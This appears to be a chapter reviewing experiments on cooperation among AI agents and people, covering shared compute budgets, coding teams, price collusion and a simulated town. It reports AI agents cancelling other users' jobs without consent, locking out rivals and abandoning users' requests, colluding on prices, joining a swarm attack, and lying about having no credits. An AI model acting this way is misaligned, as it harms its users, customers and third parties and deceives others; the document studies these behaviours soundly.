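In most of the games described so far, agents either know the payoff of each choice or learn it by playing. An AI agent that books appointments or writes software has a request from its user, some tools and often a resource that other people's agents are using at the same time, but no table of payoffs. Several recent experiments compare groups of such agents with a single agent that does all the work.

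### A shared computing budget

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of four to sixteen simulated researchers an AI agent. The researchers' jobs ran overnight on one computing cluster and drew on a shared budget of tokens, the units in which providers measure a language model's output. The budget was always too small for all the jobs. Agents could message each other, and any agent could pause or cancel any job, even another researcher's.

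In one scenario, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens from a shared budget of 100 million. One user had 40 tests to finish for an executive review on Monday, another had ten experiments for a paper, the third had 40 routine checks, and the fourth said Friday would be fine. All the jobs started automatically and, if no agent stepped in, would use up the budget in a little over five hours. None would finish, because even the shortest needed seven and a half hours. If the agents paused the less urgent work, the budget would cover all the tests for the review and half the experiments.

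The researchers also tested agents that shared a clinic's calendar, and agents that each had to get a software fix through a shared queue before a deadline. The table shows two Claude models' average results as percentages of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | Model | One agent for all users | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
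| Release queue | Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| Release queue | Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 |

Agents that shared the computing budget but couldn't send messages reached only 7 per cent with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

Agents in larger teams were more likely to be idle. In teams of four, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action during the night, but in teams of sixteen only 10 per cent did. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Idle agents did harm because their jobs kept using tokens. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a night, while Opus 5 agents never did. Teams usually finished more valuable work on nights with such interference, so Opus 5's restraint may have held its teams back.

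The best remedy was a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved results at every team size, including versions that could only give advice. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. That comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers warned the lead against equal shares but only asked the single agent to do its best for everyone.

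In the other settings, more specific instructions were enough. Agents in the release queue rarely put the most important fixes first. Their success rate reached 97 per cent once they and a team lead knew the release manager's order of priority and the lead had cut the last fix. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often gave an urgent patient a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Their success rate rose to 95 per cent when they were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call.

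A fourth experiment had personal assistants place a group order or book a trip. A single assistant honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did. The request had nearly always been sent to the assistant that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that assistant hadn't yet received the message when it paid. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed runs, 73 per cent succeeded if payment was blocked until the assistant had read its messages, compared with 46 per cent without the block.

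### Diffusion of responsibility

The agents in those experiments worked for different users, but teams with a common goal have similar problems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had one manager agent and eight coding agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders couldn't talk to one another.

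The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent of cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers measured safety as the percentage of sepsis cases caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of five Claude models, the team's average safety score was 59 points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

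Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had another language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it missed sick patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. They then estimated how much of each set-up's advantage over the ordinary team remained after accounting for these behaviours.

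| Set-up | Advantage in safety (points) | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the document, which set out what a safe program had to do. The document seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious, and it didn't make agents test more. Using the safety lead and the document together was the only remedy that worked reliably with all the models.

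Mutual review didn't close the gap, even when the researchers asked reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer could approve one coder's part or send it back, but no agent was responsible for the whole program. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for overall safety, and should fix problems in any part, didn't work either. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that a team needs an agent that is aware of the safety goal and has the authority to pursue it. The eight responsible coders had both, so it seems equally important to give the job to a single agent.

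The statistical analysis is weaker evidence than the effect of the lead. The model that read the transcripts knew how each program had performed, which could have influenced its judgements, and nobody randomly assigned teams to test or not to test. Teams also did worse, by 3 to 17 points, on a second task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. These behaviours explained that gap much less well. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on the second task, so a model's results on one task don't predict how its teams will do on another.

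### Unused capacity

Agents can also waste a resource by all making the same sensible choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to two simulated servers. Server A had broken down and recovered, but the outdated official status report still listed it as unavailable. In the key test, nine agents had one last chance to get a job done. Server A could take six jobs and server B could take two.

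The researchers showed every agent a record of a successful job on server A. Four of the five models sent nearly all their jobs there, so about six jobs succeeded, three failed and server B stood idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent two-thirds of its jobs to server B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 on average. Nine agents that each chose server A with probability 0.74, without communicating, would complete 7.4 on average.

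Agents that receive identical prompts have identical probabilities of choosing each server. Ezaki and colleagues therefore added a random number to each prompt without explaining what it was for. When the nine agents had different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs instead of 6, and Gemini improved to the same level. When all nine had the same number, Sol did worse than with no number, because whole groups of agents made the same choice. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and always chose server A.

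Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives other examples of agents making the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment named their copy of the code "mvp-game-loop".

### Free-riding or poor coordination

An idle agent in a team of sixteen looks much like a free-rider in a public goods game. The computing budget has the structure of a commons game, since an agent that leaves its jobs running while others pause theirs gets more done for its user at their expense. This advantage depends on others holding back. When most agents were idle, the budget ran out while jobs were half-finished, and the idle agents' own users suffered too.

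In the other two experiments, the agents had even less to gain. The coders shared the same goals and earned nothing by ignoring a fault. The agents choosing between servers acted against their own interests. If eight agents choose server A, a ninth has a two-in-three chance of being served there but is certain of a place on server B. The agents didn't know how many competitors they had, but when the researchers told Haiku, it still chose server A every time.

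Poor coordination and a narrow reading of instructions explain these results better than free-riding does. An agent assigned to code one part of a program has some reason to leave the rest alone, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents that exceed their instructions can also cause harm. The success of simple instructions fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because instructions can also raise contributions in public goods games. The cause affects which remedy will work, since a fine deters agents that gain by holding back but does little to change the behavior of agents that don't know the problem is their job.

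Agents with real tasks can still face a true commons problem, in which requesting a shared resource more often helps an agent only until the others do the same. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, and they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

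### Sellers that punish undercutting

Cooperation among agents can be bad for everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning agents set prices for similar products in a simulated market. The table shows the effects of two prices in that market, assuming 100 customers and a cost of 1 per item. The lower price is roughly the competitive one, at which neither seller gains by changing only its own price, and the higher is roughly what a monopolist would charge.

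| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 | 6 |
| First charges 1.47, second 1.92 | 37 | 12 | 9 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 | 27 |

Competing sellers that set prices face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price high. When they cooperate, customers, who aren't players in the game, pay more or go without.

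Each agent chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last price each seller had charged. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they couldn't communicate. After hundreds of thousands of periods, they had learned to set prices that brought their profits, on average, 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to undercut the other for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other agent cut its price to about 1.54 in response. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In over 95 per cent of cases, the undercutting agent lost more in the price war than it had gained by undercutting. When agents had no memory, and so couldn't retaliate, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

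This is direct reciprocity, as in Axelrod's tournaments, with punishment followed by a return to cooperation. With more than two sellers, cutting prices to punish one seller also hurts those who kept to the high price, just as withholding a contribution hurts cooperators in the public goods game. The sellers still colluded, but profits reached only 64 per cent of the way to the monopoly level with three sellers and 56 per cent with four, and price wars tended to be longer and harsher.

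Anagnou and Salge interpret this as a norm because the sellers sanction each other and different runs settle on different prices. Their interpretation depends on whether the price wars actually keep prices high.

### Doubts about the punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market. They found the same high prices and the same price war after a forced price cut, but they don't think the price war works as a deterrent.

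When researchers forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, its partner usually responded with a price war, just as it did after a price cut. This doesn't rule out punishment, because a rule can punish every departure from the agreed price, although punishing an increase would be odd for a cartel. But in nine pairs out of ten, prices returned to the same pattern from any starting point, so their return after a cut is weak evidence of punishment. Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that after a small cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before recovering, which would not be expected if prices simply drifted back to their resting point.

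A more serious objection is that cheating could be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-period price cut loses money in 92 per cent of pairs. But when they calculated the best way to exploit each partner, possibly over many periods, it raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. The sellers kept prices high because they had never found this strategy. In about half of Calvano and colleagues' sessions, by contrast, neither seller could gain by changing its strategy. Training may explain some of the difference, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million steps, while Calvano and colleagues waited until the strategies had stopped changing.

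The agents hadn't learned a strategy that works with other partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different runs and switched off learning, the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80 per cent. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar collapse, but their agents could keep learning and partly recovered. Agents do respond to a simple price cut with a price war, but this response is specific to pairs that learned together, and it protects high prices only against the most obvious kind of cheating.

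Most learning algorithms also don't arrive at high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard algorithms with each other in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended up at competitive prices.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to coordinate prices. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents that had a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When there was no private channel, they watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

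Matching prices don't show that agents would punish a rival for undercutting them. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested for punishment by copying a market in the middle of a run, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Q-learning agents responded to a price cut with a larger cut, as Calvano and colleagues had found. Of nine prompted language models, only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

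Some of the high prices came from a crude response to the size of the numbers in the prompt. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, Qwen3-8B's price was 1.86. It fell to 0.98 when the researchers multiplied all the amounts by ten, which leaves the game unchanged.

Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Against a rival that copied the model's last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish price cuts. Against a rival that undercut it, it learned to match the cuts. When paired with a copy of itself, each trained version earned the same cartel profits, so customers would pay the same high prices in both markets. Only the version that had learned to match cuts could make cheating unprofitable, and it did so in only four of nine training runs.

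The way a company sets up its agent can also affect prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period. Agents that saw only a summary, and chose a range of prices and probabilities every 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices when they played each other. Because the information, the timing and the form of the answer all changed together, it's hard to tell which caused the difference.

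An authority outside the market could punish the sellers instead. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that damages grow with the harm, unlike a fixed fine. In the market with 100 customers, each seller gains about 12 per period from collusion, so a single fine of 100 no longer deters sellers who expect to go undetected for nine periods.

### Agents already in use

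There is little evidence from agents in real use. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items, which found that over a third of the sellers used automated pricing in 2015. But firms seldom reveal how their software works, and high prices alone don't prove collusion.

In an Anthropic experiment based on behaviour the company had seen in actual use, three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They soon mistook each other's work for deliberate interference, locked each other out of accounts and wrote programs that shut down their rivals' work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or not at all. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the rest. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to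 a speed contest between the three versions, and the losers kept their word, although nobody could enforce the agreement, and abandoned what their users had asked for.

In more serious cases, agents have worked together against outsiders. Paliskara and colleagues mention two incidents from 2026, one involving the AI company Hugging Face and one in which a swarm of agents took over a public wiki. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents carried out an attack using methods that other agents had posted on a shared message board. It found no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the swarm. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this, but the agents may also have seen nothing wrong with the attack. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

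## How the simulations compare with human behaviour

Few records show how deployed AI agents treat free-riders, but since the early 1990s economists have studied how people treat them, often with the same games that modellers use. These experiments are the obvious test for simulations meant to explain human cooperation.

### Paying to punish strangers

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play the four-player public goods game, with the usual 20 tokens each. Some students stayed in the same group, while others joined a new, randomly drawn group every round. All played ten rounds in which they could punish and ten in which they couldn't. Each punishment point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

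| Groups | Punishment possible | Mean contribution, all rounds | Mean contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New every round | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same four players | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same four players | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

When punishment became possible after ten rounds without it, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had been punished. Students punished low contributors most. In the fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. At about that rate, a free-rider among three full contributors would lose about 30 of 44 tokens, and the punishment would cost the three contributors about 8 tokens in total.

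Neither reputation nor lasting partnerships can explain these results. The screen listed the contributions in a new order every round, so nobody could follow one member's behaviour, and punishment also worked in groups that changed every round. The students never learned who had punished whom, so they couldn't punish members who failed to punish free-riders, and cooperation held without any metanorm.

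Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger, which their subjects felt more strongly the further a free-rider fell below the group's standard. The envious learners of Hughes and colleagues, whose designers gave them a motive to punish, are the closest simulated equivalent. Axelrod's agents are less like the human subjects, because they punish bystanders and defectors only because selection favours it. Evolutionary models are meant to explain how people came to have such a motive, which a two-hour session can't test.

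In the rounds without punishment, contributions declined, but the students saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't identify and copy a high earner, as agents do under payoff-biased imitation. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, instead explain such declines by the fact that many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give somewhat less than the others. If everyone gives 80 per cent of the others' last average, contributions that start at 10 tokens each fall to 1.3 by the tenth round, although nobody set out to free-ride.

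Language models don't reliably reproduce this decline. In Teo's experiment, contributions stayed level or rose at every model size.

### Choosing sanctions and misusing them

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues for language models. In the original experiment, people chose before each of 30 rounds whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, more than 90 per cent had joined it and were contributing almost everything they could, while contributions in the other group had fallen close to zero.

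This fits the models of competition between groups, in which people leave or copy groups according to how well they do. It fits simple payoff-biased imitation less well, because many newcomers also began to punish, which lowered their own earnings. The conformity in Henrich and Boyd's model could explain why they did so. Llama-3.3-70B's average contribution was similar to that of people, but its agents chose the sanctioning group in every round, whereas people had to learn its advantages.

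Human averages also differ from place to place. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported results from students in 16 cities who played the same game. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Students in some cities punished high contributors almost as much as low ones, and in several cities the chance to punish did not significantly raise contributions. Such antisocial punishment was more common where people reported weaker norms of civic cooperation and where the rule of law was weaker.

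These results support Rand and Nowak's decision to let free-riders in their model punish cooperators. They also suggest that a single group of people is a poor benchmark for human behaviour in general. Teo compared the Qwen models with 96 students in St. Gallen, one of the cities where punishment worked well. Models that fine generous members would resemble the students in Athens more closely, although the models, unlike people, seldom do so in revenge.

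### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people pay to punish in experiments, but argued that there was little evidence that such punishment sustains cooperation outside them. According to the anthropological studies he reviewed, people in small societies without rulers mostly deal with free-riders by gossip, ridicule or avoidance, which involve little sacrifice. When they use violence, they usually agree on it first, so that no individual has to face the offender's revenge alone. Elinor Ostrom had documented that groups that manage forests or irrigation well tend to appoint monitors and set fines together.

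Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr replied that coordinated punishment still depends on individuals being willing to take part. They also argued that punishment that places a heavy burden on the punisher is rare because the threat of it works. This second argument is sound, since punishers in most models have little to do once free-riding has almost disappeared, but it explains only why punishment is infrequent. Guala's evidence also covers the punishments that do take place, most of which place little burden on the punisher or are shared.

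Field studies support parts of both positions. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 that the Turkana, herders in East Africa who have no central authority, fine or beat men who desert or show cowardice on cattle raids. Raiding parties can include several hundred warriors, many of whom barely know each other, so punishment seems to support large-scale cooperation. However, the community usually discusses the offence and agrees on the penalty, much as Guala would expect.

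If Guala is right about the form that punishment takes, the simulations that best fit human behaviour are those in which agents refuse to help others with a bad reputation or contribute to enforcement in advance, as in Sigmund and colleagues' punishment fund. The models in which a lone agent gives up some of its payoff to punish each offence fit worst. A 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Samuel Bowles is closer to the field evidence. Its agents first signal that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others signal too, and each punisher loses less as more take part.

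### Possibility, explanation and forecasting

Researchers can use a simulation to show that an outcome is possible, explain a real case or forecast what will happen. Each use requires more evidence than the one before.

A model can show that something is possible simply by producing it from assumptions that the reader accepts. Axelrod's tournaments showed that cooperation can survive among self-interested programs without any authority. His metanorms game showed that punishing bystanders can establish a norm, although Galán and Izquierdo found that the norm could collapse in longer runs, which limits the result without refuting it. Such models are most useful for refuting claims that something must be the case. In Boyd and Richerson's model, for example, moralists can enforce a rule that makes everyone poorer, so the fact that a group enforces a custom doesn't prove that the custom benefits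 the group.

It is harder to tell which assumption made the outcome possible. Galán and Izquierdo warn that a detail the designer considered unimportant may be responsible. They argue that a conclusion about metanorms in general should hold in every program that implements the idea equally well. Axelrod's conclusion fails that test, because the norm collapsed under other reasonable selection rules.

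To explain a real case with a model, researchers also have to identify the model's elements in that case. Axelrod used tit for tat to explain the informal truces of the First World War, in which soldiers in opposing trenches avoided killing each other as long as the other side did the same. The philosopher Eckhart Arnold objects that the historical evidence explains these truces without the simulation, and that nobody could measure the soldiers' payoffs. He extends this criticism to Axelrod's whole tradition, in which researchers published many simulations but seldom checked them against data.

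In a 1997 book, Axelrod defended such models as thought experiments that help people understand basic processes, such as how retaliation can protect cooperation, rather than as accurate representations of particular cases. This is a good defence of the tournaments as demonstrations of what is possible. But with it Axelrod concedes Arnold's main point, because showing that a process could have produced the truces doesn't explain them. The missing payoffs matter a good deal in the trenches, since different payoffs can favour different strategies.

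Arnold's standard is demanding, but researchers can meet it. Fischbacher and Gächter, for example, measured how much each person wanted to give in response to others' contributions, separately from the game in which contributions declined. They could then check whether those preferences accounted for the decline.

Axelrod-style models lack the numbers needed for forecasting. For example, nobody has measured a mutation rate for vengefulness, so the metanorms game can't be used to predict how long norms will last in a village or a profession. A more modest forecast, that contributions will rise when people can punish free-riders, held in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, but Herrmann and colleagues found that even this depends on where the people live.

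### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models seem to offer a way around this problem. They have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so a researcher might hope to forecast how people would react to a new rule by testing it on simulated people.

One obstacle to comparing models with people is that the models may recognise a famous game, an objection that critics raised about the naming game. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment with the El Farol Bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if it isn't crowded. Shortening the name to "Bar" in the prompt didn't change what the agents did. The name may have had no influence, or the models may have recognised the problem from its structure.

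Teo's results suggest that models adjust only partly to the type of game. The Qwen models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, as the theory of repeated games recommends, but they didn't reduce their contributions when the prompt announced the last round. Teo cites a benchmark of 25 other models that did defect in the last round, and whose cooperation rates varied 48-fold. Whether a simulated person behaves like a real one therefore depends heavily on the model used, and small changes in wording can also shift the model's choices.

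Anagnou and Salge object more fundamentally that the experimenter decides what is at stake. A prompt may tell agents to maximise their points, or at least explain how they earn them, and the agents then act as if points mattered. They argue that the payoffs largely determine the outcome, so the experiment reveals little about what the models would treat as important without them. Experiments with people specify payoffs too, but researchers already know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory. A model also cannot exchange its points for anything, whereas Fehr and Gächter's students took home $34 on average.

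The objection is right about what these experiments leave out, but it overstates how much the payoffs determine the agents' behaviour. In Huynh and colleagues' risk-free game, Grok 4.20 gave away almost all its units despite having a selfish goal. Something in the model itself, even if only confusion, must have contributed to this behaviour.

To find out what models bring with them, Anagnou and Salge propose three comparisons:

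1. Researchers give some agents explicit payoffs and others only a description that leaves the agents to judge what matters. Any difference in behaviour should show what the models themselves treat as a stake.
2. They compare a model before and after the final training that makes it a helpful assistant. A tendency that is already present in the earlier version must come from the text the model learned from.
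3. They put the agents in a group and apply the removal test, checking whether the group's regularities outlast the agents' power over one another's stakes. They could also run this test on a replay of records from a system in actual use.

In one study, language models voted in a simulated meeting on questions without a correct answer. Five of six models agreed with their colleagues more often when they had a social reason to, such as ballots that showed their names or votes that would count in a performance review. No prompt awarded points for agreeing. Teo found that Qwen models without the final training made lower opening contributions than the finished models, so that training probably explains some of the finished models' generosity.

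The first comparison can't completely separate the two sources, because the experimenter also put the performance review in the prompt, even if the model has to work out why it matters. In the third, Anagnou and Salge advise researchers to measure what agents do after a sanction, because a language model may apologise, promise to improve and then carry on as before.

### A simulated town in the news

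Most of these experiments use a single game. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) instead put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, where they could choose from more than 120 actions, including writing blogs, passing laws and committing arson. The researchers ran four towns on one model each and a fifth on a mixture of models. The crime counts in the table come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account of the project.

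| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| All four models | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, within about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 |

Fortune (2026) described Claude's town as a largely stable democracy and reported that Grok's ended in extinction after 183 crimes. The OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), a computer-generated entry in its AI incident monitor, treated the collapse as a harm to communities. The entry also said that Gemini had "maintained order", although Gemini's town had the most crimes.

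Grok's agents appear to have died from lack of energy, according to Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), who examined the published records in *Guardrails Between Agents*. These reports can give the impression that the agents killed each other, but an agent could die only by running out of energy or by a vote of the others. GPT-5-mini's agents all died too, after committing almost no crimes. Agents had to spend credits to recharge, so the extinctions may reflect how well the models looked after themselves more than how they treated each other.

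The prompts also encouraged some of the violence. According to the prompts, agents would die without energy and needed influence, which they could gain by writing good blogs but also by punching or intimidating others. The same passage stated that violence was a crime. One agent's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town with a later Grok model, and in one experiment the agent with this role committed 90 per cent of the crimes. They were testing their own company's software and had to guess some of the original rules, so this is only indirect evidence about the first town.

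Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' explanation that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. This doesn't fit well with the records from Grok's town, where the first punch came within hours and half the agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

Emergence AI also reports that peaceful Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics" in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. The evidence is three acts by one Claude agent, out of more than 4,000 actions. After a Gemini agent burned down the Claude agent's home twice, the Claude agent threatened it once and stole from it twice. This looks more like retaliation than the adoption of a new norm, since the Claude agent didn't threaten or steal from anyone else.

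Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in an all-Grok town and in 0.4 per cent in a mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them in the mixed town. But Grok agents filled all ten roles in the first town and only three in the second, where a Gemini agent had the job of creating conflict, so the difference may also come from the roles.

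The design supports the claim that the same town, roles and prompts can produce very different societies when the model changes. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and saw the same broad pattern, although they published figures for only one run of each and made no statistical claims about the models. The results don't support a forecast of how these models would behave in a company, because the town's prompts recommended punching other agents to gain influence and a company's prompts would not. The simulations also reveal little about enforcement, because reporting a crime to the town's police had no effect.

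The clearest free-riding took place in Claude's town, which had no crime. Agents there told others that they had no credits and would shut down without help, although records showed that they had credits left. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages, more than in any other town, but these came from only a few episodes because an agent often sent the same appeal to several others. The rules didn't reward this more in Claude's town than elsewhere. Researchers could test whether the model or the threat of death was responsible by running the town again with agents that can't die and checking whether the begging stops.
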